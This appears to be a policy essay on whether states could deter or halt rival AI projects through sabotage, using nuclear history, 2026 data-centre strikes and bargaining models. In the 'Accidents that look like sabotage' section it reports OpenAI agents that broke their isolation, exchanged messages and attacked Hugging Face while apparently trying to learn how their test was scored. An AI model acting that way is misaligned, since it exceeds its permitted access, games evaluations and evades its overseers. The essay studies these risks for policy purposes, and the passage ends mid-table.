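Evidence of a rival's progress often reveals how the rival achieved it. A research log that shows a training method working also describes the method, and a copy of a model's weights is both the best proof of the model's ability and the model itself. Arnold notes that watching a rival's progress differs little from stealing the means to reach the goal first.

Anthropic faced a small version of this problem with METR's study. The company removed much of the evidence before publication, including what was driving the speed-up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing those details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. A spy who stole the full version would learn how quickly Anthropic was moving and how to speed up a rival project. *Against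 racing to AGI* (2025) points out that thefts much less ambitious than taking the weights could erase a substantial part of a leader's advantage.

Theft might make an attack less likely. Delaney reasons that if China could keep stealing American models well into a recursion, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no need for sabotage. He adds that China might still fall behind because it has fewer chips to run the stolen models on.

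A rival that steals enough to close the gap creates a tight race, in which both sides have the most reason to cut corners. In the model behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Stealing the leader's work is a quick way to catch up, but the thief may not gain the leader's understanding of how to use the technology safely. The leader cannot know whether an intruder came to observe or to steal, so it will try to keep all intruders out, and the rival will have to judge the project mainly by its buildings.

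## Would sabotage stop an AI project or only delay it?

A government might attack a rival's AI project and still fail to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already cripple any frontier project, because each one needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue training elsewhere. Abecassis argues in an essay for MIRI that sabotage would probably only slow the work down, and Rehman and his RAND colleagues doubt that even a credible threat would deter a determined rival. MAIM deters mainly by denial (convincing a state that its project would be stopped), so a quick recovery from sabotage would seriously undermine it.

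### What an attack can destroy

Damage to software is usually the easiest to undo. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training and monitor its performance closely, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference and go back to the last good copy. If they save a copy daily and take three days to notice the damage, they lose at most four days of a run that may last months.

Damage that nobody notices could do far more harm than damage that is noticed. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden faults in American models, or merely claim that it had. The project would still finish on time, but the American armed forces might not dare to use the result.

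Hardware takes longer to replace than files. Malware can destroy both, but a big project's chips may come from several manufacturers and be run by several operators. Abecassis thinks staff would probably spot such an attack and cut the power before it reached most of the chips. Missiles and drones would also have to hit enough sites to matter. The damage would last much longer if the attacker could also block the supply of new chips.

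Delaney lists some attacks that could set a project back by years. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronics across much of the country. He thinks China is much more likely to use cyberattacks, the least extreme attacks on his list. In general, a project could recover fastest from the methods a state would be most willing to use.

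### Stuxnet, Iraq and Syria

Nuclear programmes provide the longest record of this kind of attack. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts believe the United States and Israel built, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Centrifuges enrich uranium, raising its share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected roughly 1,000 of the 9,000 centrifuges it could have reached, or about 11%. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials estimated the attack had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Other experts were sceptical because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered.

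An attack can also destroy its target and still leave the larger problem unsolved. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) to argue that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The programme had to take a slower, harder technical route and was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

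Syria is the best evidence that sabotage can stop a project rather than only delay it. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria had built it in secret with North Korean help. The government denied that it was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and, as far as outsiders know, never tried to build another.

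Iraq had oil money and scientists who could try another method, while Syria relied on a foreign partner and seems to have had no alternative. The United States and China are more like Iraq, since both have many data centres and many engineers who can train a model. But a state that must import its best chips is partly in Syria's position, and American export controls are meant to keep China in that position.

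### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". In an early assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the delay was only a few months, but in early July a Pentagon spokesman said it was one to two years. The strikes did not settle the matter, and in late February 2026, about eight months later, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump has long insisted the purpose was to prevent Iran from building a nuclear weapon, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

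Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute over the damage, because inspectors have lost track of the uranium. Before the strikes, the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost every day. By its last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons need. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has warned that this could be enough for up to ten bombs (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). On 13 November 2026 the agency told its member states that it still could not verify the location of this material or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

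Inspectors kept some access at first after the strikes. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged site at least once, except an unfinished power plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Iran kept them out of the bombed sites, so they studied commercial satellite images. They saw vehicles at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but could not tell the purpose of either.

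The new war began a day after the agency circulated those findings, and the attackers hit nuclear facilities again. In September, inspectors managed to visit the Bushehr power plant but no other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

Inspectors have never seen Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan, one of the plants that worry them most. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the new plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels at Isfahan, but its exact location remains unconfirmed.

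The strikes on Iran wrecked equipment that inspectors had been able to watch and left them unable to find the uranium. Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. A state that bombed a rival's data centres might similarly lose whatever ability it had to inspect the rival's AI work. It could also never be sure of having destroyed the last copy of a model's weights, because the owner can copy them to any number of places.

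### Data centres under attack in 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone that hit nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. Reuters called the attack in the UAE the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. The drones started fires and cut off power, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage.

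More than six months later, over 130 of Amazon's computing services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, and Amazon had restored only five in each country, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. Those who moved in time could carry on despite the disruption.

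The United States and Israel retaliated in kind in April, hitting a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supports Iran's national AI platform, according to Iranian media quoted in News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026).

Russia and Ukraine also began striking each other's data centres in the autumn. Russian strikes forced Parkovyi, a data centre in central Kyiv, to close permanently by 1 October, but its operator said that clients' data was already at backup sites in the European Union, according to UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026). On 19 October, Russian ballistic missiles damaged another Kyiv data centre beyond repair, according to Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026).

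Ukraine's reply was more like an attack on a large AI project. Between 8 and 11 October, its drones hit three of the five data centres of Yandex, a Russian company often compared to Google. Yandex said it restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other sites in Russia, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026).

Yandex's AI work may take much longer to recover. An investigation by the outlet T-Invariant, summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), reported that the strikes shut down all three of the supercomputers Yandex used to develop its models. It estimated that cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and that sanctions could make replacing damaged Nvidia chips take years. This account may be too pessimistic. Yandex has not disclosed the condition of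 the supercomputers, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, and Ukrainian media have an interest in reporting heavy damage.

If the estimates are roughly right, they support Hendrycks and Khoja's point that saved copies are of little use to a developer with nowhere to run them. A banking app can move to another building if its owner has a copy of the data and some ordinary servers, but a training run needs thousands of scarce chips working together, and few companies keep a second set idle. The leading American companies would probably recover sooner than Yandex, because they have far more sites and can buy new chips without worrying about sanctions.

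The attacks have also begun to change plans for data centres. The UAE is considering splitting a planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of sites across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Officials have also raised the possibility of building underground. Construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. If owners respond to each attack by spreading out, later attacks will do less harm.

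### War games

Since no state is known to have attacked a rival's frontier AI project in peacetime, some of the evidence comes from games. Abecassis describes two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. Players commonly had the United States and China use covert sabotage against each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development.

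He admits that the sample is limited and does not say how many games it includes. Games are also a poor measure of sabotage's effect, because the designer or referee has to decide how much damage an attack does. They are better evidence of what people in those roles choose to do. In these games, the threat of sabotage did not persuade the players to give up their own projects.

### Why a secret weapon makes a poor threat

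A government that wants to deter a rival's AI project has to convince the rival in advance that it could disable the project. This is fairly easy with missiles, which the rival can count and watch in tests, but a cyberweapon usually depends on a weakness that the target has not found. If Washington described the weakness to prove its threat, Chinese engineers would repair it. Without those details, Beijing might assume that Washington was bluffing.

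A state that reveals a secret capability may influence its rival in peacetime, but it gives the rival a chance to find an answer before a war. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that the choice depends on how easily the state could replace the capability and how well the rival could respond. By that reasoning, most cyberweapons are better kept secret, because a software repair may take only days or weeks. After security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, software companies fixed the flaws it had used, and Iran could clean its computers.

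This limits the early sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja would use as a warning. The target would learn something about the attacker's methods from each warning, and the attacker might use up one of the weapons behind its threat. This would matter less to a state with a large stock of such weapons, especially if AI helped it find new weaknesses faster than the other side could repair them.

Physical attacks depend much less on secrecy. An insurer quoted in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) says owners can do little to harden data centres against bombs and drones. A rival would therefore know that missiles could wreck its buildings, but it might well doubt that anyone would dare to fire them. It would have less reason to doubt that a state would launch a cyberattack, since states already do so regularly, but they cannot easily prove that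 the next one would work.

### How reliable sabotage has to be

A simple sum shows how much depends on reliability. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and thinks that it has a 50% chance of winning the race if nobody interferes. The project costs 5. If sabotage succeeds, the project ends and the government loses a further 10, for example in ruined equipment. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage succeeds. On average, racing is worth

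50 × (1 − *s*) − 5 − 10 × *s* = 45 − 60*s*.

Staying out of the race has a value of zero, so this government does better by racing as long as 60*s* is less than 45, where *s* is the probability that sabotage succeeds. Sabotage therefore has to succeed more than 75% of the time to deter it.

The table shows what happens when the prize changes and everything else stays the same.

| Value of the prize | Racing pays unless sabotage succeeds more than |
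|---|---|
| 50 | 57% of the time |
| 100 | 75% |
| 200 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% |

The people most worried about a rival's superintelligence tend to value the prize most highly, and at that value the required success rate is far above any that sabotage has achieved so far. The alternative is to increase the loss from failure. With a prize of 1,000, the further loss would have to rise from 10 to 160 to bring the required rate back to 75%. To do that, the saboteur would probably have to threaten things other than the AI project, which is deterrence by punishment. Abecassis expects MAIM to end up relying on punishment, which he considers more likely to escalate than denial.

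The calculation also assumes that successful sabotage ends the project, which favors the saboteur. Suppose instead that sabotage is certain but leaves the government some chance of winning later. With a prize of 100, racing is still worthwhile if that chance is above 15%, because the expected gain then exceeds the cost of 5 plus the loss of 10. Sabotage that cut the chance of winning from 50% to 20% would be a serious setback, but the project would still be worthwhile.

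However, a saboteur can try more than once. Four independent attempts with a 30% chance each have a 76% chance of at least one success, although the target would learn from the early failures. Governments also tend to dislike risk, as Abecassis notes, so one might turn down a gamble even if it is favorable on average. He adds that fear of losing the race could instead make leaders more reckless than usual.

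### What a delay is worth

A delay may be enough to stop a country from dominating the others, since dominance depends on a lead. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China was only about six months behind the United States. If that gap still held, a six-month delay to only the American projects would close it. A reply defending MAIM, posted below their essay, treats stealing a model's weights as arguably a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the gap.

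Delaney therefore counts a delay of at least six months as success. He estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a threat that is quite likely to cause a delay can still be unlikely to change the other side's policy.

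If the two countries sabotage each other, as in the games Abecassis describes, the gap between them may hardly change. The delay then helps mainly if somebody uses the time. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use it to work out an arrangement they can verify. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. Safety researchers would also have longer to learn how to control advanced AI systems.

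Iran's history gives mixed support to this hope. After Stuxnet, Iran signed an agreement in 2015 that limited its enrichment to 3.67%. Sanctions probably contributed much more to that agreement than the worm did, but the New York Times reported that one aim of the cyberattacks was to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran in the meantime. The strikes of June 2025 did far more damage than Stuxnet, but three rounds of talks in early 2026 produced no deal before the next war began. In November, The Business Times reported that negotiations on international limits had not got under way since the fighting eased in April. Stuxnet had left the inspectors in place, so the negotiators in 2015 still knew roughly how much uranium they were bargaining over.

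## Does the threat of sabotage lead to war or to agreement?

After an attack on its AI project, a government can rebuild, retaliate or negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of such attacks to push rivals towards an agreement, while Mazarr and his RAND colleagues expect it to bring them closer to war. Both predictions depend on how governments behave when they see a rival about to become much stronger. Political scientists have long studied this behaviour with simple bargaining models.

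### Why states fight over power that a rival does not have yet

War is puzzling if governments are rational, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. If both sides could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the destruction. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail to do so. Each side has an incentive to bluff about its strength and resolve, so either may misjudge what the other would accept. They may also be unable to make credible promises, because no higher authority enforces agreements.

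Theorists call this inability to make a believable promise a commitment problem. It is most dangerous when one side is growing stronger. The rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, and control of the first superintelligence might be one of them. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that disputes over such prizes are commitment problems too. Because war is costly, there is always some arrangement that both sides would prefer to war, even if they only draw lots for the prize, but the loser may not accept the result. Similarly, two governments could agree to share the benefits of a superintelligence, but whichever of them ran it could later stop sharing.

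Powell traces both preventive and preemptive attacks to large, rapid shifts in power. In a simplified version of his model, a declining state that looks far ahead does better by attacking when

rise in the rival's chance of winning a war > both sides' combined costs of war,

with the costs measured as fractions of everything at stake. Suppose the rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance once its AI project is complete. If war would cost each side 0.1, attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state. If it waits, its rival will be able to get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting and will settle for no less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.2. It therefore attacks. If war would cost each side 0.25, attacking now is worth only 0.25, while waiting could leave it with as much as 0.35, so it has no reason to attack. The shift is 0.4 in both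 cases, but the combined cost is 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other.

The rising state can offer its rival concessions to keep the peace, but only those it can make before the shift is complete. It can make concessions for thirty years if the shift takes that long, but if the shift takes six months, even very generous concessions may not make up for the rival's decades of weakness afterwards. Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress is therefore reassuring even for someone who thinks AI will eventually change the balance of power completely.

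Sabotage changes the calculation because it harms the attacker far less than war would. With the same invented figures, a cyberattack with an even chance of preventing the shift would spare the attacker an average loss of 0.2, so it would be worthwhile if the expected losses from the attack, including any retaliation, were smaller than that. States might therefore sabotage projects that they would never go to war over. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that a small war can grow out of something smaller and can turn into a big one.

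He also explains why retaliation might not stay small. A state that is losing the race might be glad to lose its own AI projects if it could destroy the leader's more advanced ones. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something other than that state's data centres, and would then be closer to a general war if the threat failed.

### The hair-trigger argument

Schelling described another way two sides can end up fighting when neither wants to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and finds a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

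The more a government gains by striking first, the less afraid it has to be before it strikes. Suppose that it loses nothing in peace, 10 if it suffers a surprise attack, and 6 if it strikes first, because the victim can still retaliate. Striking first makes sense only if the chance that the rival is about to attack is above 60%. If surprise attacks become more effective and the loss from striking first falls to 2, the threshold falls to 20%. The rival makes the same calculation, so when one government becomes more alarmed, the other has more reason to expect an attack.

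The units that would sabotage a half-finished AI model are a more immediate threat than the model itself. Mueller points out that a state could protect its AI projects by attacking its rival's offensive capabilities before the rival used them. Suppose Washington and Beijing had each hidden malware in the other's data centres. Either might trigger its malware in a crisis, fearing that the other side would soon find and remove it.

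Mazarr, Mueller and Rehman based their 2025 criticism of MAIM on a similar fear. They predicted that two governments would watch each other obsessively and could easily misread what they saw, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr added that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent any attack. If so, sabotage will stop being possible at some point that nobody can predict.

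A rough calculation shows why an unknown deadline matters. Suppose a government rates the harm it would suffer from attacking at 20 and the harm from its rival getting a monopoly at 100. If it waits a month, there is a 10% chance of a settlement that makes the attack unnecessary and some chance that the rival becomes impossible to stop. If neither happens, the government attacks at the end of the month. Waiting is better only if the chance of the rival becoming impossible to stop is below 2.5%. In this example the government should keep talking if that risk is 1% and attack if it is 5%, but no intelligence service could reliably tell the two apart.

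Mazarr's warning in the RAND criticism that the threat of sabotage would put countries on a hair trigger is hard to reconcile with his claim that the basic threat isn't credible. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If an attack plainly could not work, the threat of one should not make leaders quick to strike. The warning and the claim can both be right only if leaders are unsure what an attack would achieve, or would settle for sabotage that did partial damage.

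Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these pressures. They think rational states need some cooperative measures to avoid escalation, such as MAIM's agreed steps of escalation.

These measures would help with misjudgement, but not much with the commitment problem. A government that understands exactly how much its rival is about to gain may have more reason to attack. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. As British leaders learned more about Hitler's aims, they became more confident that no concession they could accept would satisfy him, and this brought war closer.

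MAIM's proposal that rivals leave their projects exposed is a better answer. If a government can sabotage a project next month as easily as it can today, it does not need to act now. But the pressure to strike early would return if the project's owner began to harden its sites, or if its AI became good enough at cyber defence to protect itself.

MAIM could also become a burden to maintain. Powell shows that a state may go to war because it expects to lose more by deterring its rival indefinitely than by trying to eliminate the threat. Rivals under MAIM would have to keep penetrating each other's networks and replacing weapons that no longer worked. Since Hendrycks and Khoja want the arrangement to last only some years, this is a problem mainly if the rivals don't reach the promised agreement.

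### When a preventive attack is likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which states might attack over AGI. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on what kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what they would lose by taking it, and whether they think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. This last factor includes the fear that the rival will make intolerable demands once it is stronger. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes a passage that describes the extreme case. Leaders might attack if they believed that AGI would put them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that they could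 prevent this by force without starting a general war.

The probability is low partly because leaders would have to hold several beliefs at once. If there were four such beliefs, each independent and with an even chance of being held, leaders would hold all four about 6% of the time. In practice the beliefs would not be independent, because a government that already considers its rival murderous will more readily believe the worst about the rival's technology.

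The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to last. Clark notes that explaining powerful AI to policymakers could make them more willing to attack. This is a particular problem for MAIM, because governments have to take superintelligence seriously before they will threaten sabotage over it, and those that take it most seriously are the most likely to go further than sabotage.

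Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM focuses mostly on a trailing state sabotaging the leader, so this finding suggests that its proponents may be worrying about the wrong state. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know what the technology could do and might use it to make the attack easier, while a trailing state would have to rely on a forecast. The nuclear precedent is more reassuring, since the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

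### Two attacks on China that never came

China's nuclear programme twice brought a superpower close to the kind of decision that MAIM would require. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified documents to reconstruct the American debate between 1960 and 1964. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his officials considered air strikes and discussed sending commandos from Taiwan.

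In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, then argued that a few Chinese weapons would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political costs and military risks of an attack. Bombers might also miss sites Washington did not know about, and China could rebuild. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested one the following month.

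American intelligence analysts wrongly expected China's bomb to contain plutonium and suspected a plant at Baotou of producing that plutonium. The Chinese had used enriched uranium from elsewhere, so a successful raid on Baotou would not have stopped the test.

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and had become an enemy of the Soviet Union. In March their troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites, and the Nixon administration made clear that it opposed the idea. The Soviet Union did not attack, and historians still disagree about how seriously its leaders considered doing so. They would have risked some nuclear retaliation and a long war against a country of about 800 million people.

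In Powell's terms, the Americans expected a small shift in power and a high cost. The Soviets may have feared a larger shift, but their costs were higher too. Israel and the United States did bomb nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. On this record, fear of retaliation has restrained attackers more reliably than doubts about the danger have. This suggests that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres. The record is less reassuring about cyberattacks, which were not an option in 1964, and the leaders involved did not think that a rival's next test could decide everything.

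### Accidents that look like sabotage

A government might also retaliate for an attack that no state ordered. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems without being told to. The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR found that the roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The attackers seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test they were taking would be scored.

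To the victim, very little of this would have looked like an accident. Hundreds of coordinated intruders were attacking an important AI platform, with a motive that no investigator would have thought of first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The other prominent case, the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, was less likely to cause a crisis, because Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect Washington of a hostile act.

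If the victim had been a Chinese company training a frontier model, Beijing might have had to decide how to respond during the week when even OpenAI did not know what had happened. Investigators would have found American software, perhaps running on American servers, inside a site that American strategists had publicly discussed disabling. The White House could have truthfully denied responsibility, but it would have issued the same denial if it had ordered the attack.

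A policy of sabotage would make the innocent explanation harder to believe. Suppose the evidence is twice as likely if a rival sent the intruder as if nobody did. A government that expects one in twenty such intrusions to be sabotage would put the chance of sabotage at about 10%. If both powers had adopted MAIM and the government expected half of all such intrusions to be sabotage, the same evidence would raise its estimate to 67%.

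The confusion would also help real saboteurs, who could claim that their agents had escaped from a safety test. Such claims might prevent some retaliation, but they would weaken sabotage as a warning and make honest explanations less believable, including those sent through the new incident channel. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out, but their argument does not cover cases in which the victim blames the wrong government, or blames a government for an accident.

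One precedent is the explosion of the American battleship *Maine* in Havana harbour in February 1898, which killed more than 260 men. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, much of the American press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 an investigation led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had probably started inside the ship, most likely with a fire in a coal bunker.

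The United States was already quarrelling with Spain over Cuba, so the explosion did not cause the war by itself. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because somebody always has to decide to fight. An AI agent that breaks into a laboratory is therefore unlikely to start a war between governments that are on good terms. A break-in is much more dangerous when one government is already looking for a reason to attack the other.

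Uncertainty can also make governments more cautious. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon notes that widespread cyber intrusion leaves commanders unsure whether their own systems will work, and whether a failure is the enemy's doing or their own fault. If both sides have similar doubts, he thinks this could be a mild force for peace, because starting any complex operation becomes riskier. But Rendall and colleagues worry about undetected intrusions. A state might go into a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its forces, so both sides might expect to win.

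### Whether threats bring inspectors

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", because governments exposed to sabotage would have a reason to accept inspectors. Abecassis finds this circular, since the threat of sabotage itself depends on what inspectors would see. The early history of nuclear arms control shows how an offer of inspections can fail and how rivals can get around this problem.

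In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to fuel production, and have the right to inspect. The Security Council would punish violators, and no country could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the controls were working.

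Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, then work out the controls. Each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have had to open its territory and abandon its programme in return for an American promise. Even if Washington kept the promise, its scientists would still know how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists would not. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

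Baruch's plan shows that its nuclear monopoly gave the United States very little power to obtain inspection, because the Soviet Union preferred to catch up. An American offer to freeze AI development while the United States was ahead could fail for the same reason. The plan is not a direct test of MAIM, however, because it did not come with a threat of attack.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began under very different conditions. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on missile defences in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea. A year later the US Senate voted to fund an American missile defence, and within days Moscow announced it was ready to talk. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. By then the Soviet Union had roughly as many intercontinental missiles as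 the United States. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers.

Pressure seems to have contributed, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. But the Americans were threatening to build something, not to attack Soviet missile factories. Rough equality also made the bargain easier, because neither side had to accept permanent inferiority. The agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries went on to add more warheads.

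SALT is also a partial answer to the charge of circularity. Each side had already learned most of what it needed to know about the other's launchers from satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors first, and the agreements prohibited interference with the satellites. A limit on large data centres could work similarly, because satellites can find them. But this approach would not work for a limit on the AI research inside them, which is where Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line, so Abecassis's objection still applies there.

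The United States and China are less evenly matched in AI than the superpowers were in missiles by 1969, but each could damage the other's projects. That may be enough to start talks, since China could do a great deal of harm without having the best model. It is less certain that the leading country would accept limits, because it would be giving up an advantage, whereas the superpowers in 1972 mostly gave up the chance of gaining one.

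Threats of attack have a more troubling record. In 1969 the Soviet threat probably helped persuade China to negotiate. Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened on 20 October. But China's leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing beforehand and put their forces on alert. China accepted no limits on its nuclear weapons, and it soon sought better relations with the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival.

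Japan in 1941 is a worse case, which Mueller cites as an example of a state launching a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil and wanted Japan to withdraw its troops from China. Japanese leaders knew their navy would weaken as its fuel ran down, so they attacked while they could still fight. Pressure on a rival's supply of AI chips would do less immediate damage than an oil embargo, but it could create the same kind of deadline if the rival's leaders believed they were falling behind for good.

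A government has no reason to comply with even a severe threat if it expects to be attacked anyway. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller writes that inducements work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well. For AI, a state that admitted inspectors might receive advanced chips in instalments, which would stop if it expelled them. The inspecting state would also have to make a concession, such as removing its malware from the other's data centres. Otherwise, a government that opened its sites would be helping its rival choose targets.

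## What inspection achieved for nuclear and chemical weapons

Long before AI, governments worried that inspectors would help a rival choose its targets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this worry is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. The record of nuclear and chemical treaties mostly supports this argument, though negotiators have sometimes worked around the problem.

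### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation for arms races, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look everywhere. But the rival would also learn things unrelated to the treaty. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles will also see how it is defended. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

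A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows when an agreement can meet both requirements. Suppose an agreement saves the two sides a combined 10 by preventing an arms race or a war, and a state caught cheating loses that much. Cheating costs 1 a year and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 40, so it is worth 3 on average. A state will comply if cheating carries at least a 30% chance of losing the 10. In 10% of cases the finished weapon would reveal the cheating, so inspectors have to catch about 22% of the remaining attempts while they are still under way.

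The inspecting state must also prefer the agreement to an attack. The inspected state could always expel the inspectors and arm openly, so it needs 3 of the 10 to prefer the agreement. That leaves 7 for the inspecting state, so the agreement fails if what the inspectors learn raises the value of attacking by more than 7. The table compares this case with two harder ones.

| | Slow cheating, inspections reveal little | Slow cheating, inspections reveal a lot | Fast cheating, inspections reveal little |
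|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat's chance of success each year | 10% | 10% | 20% |
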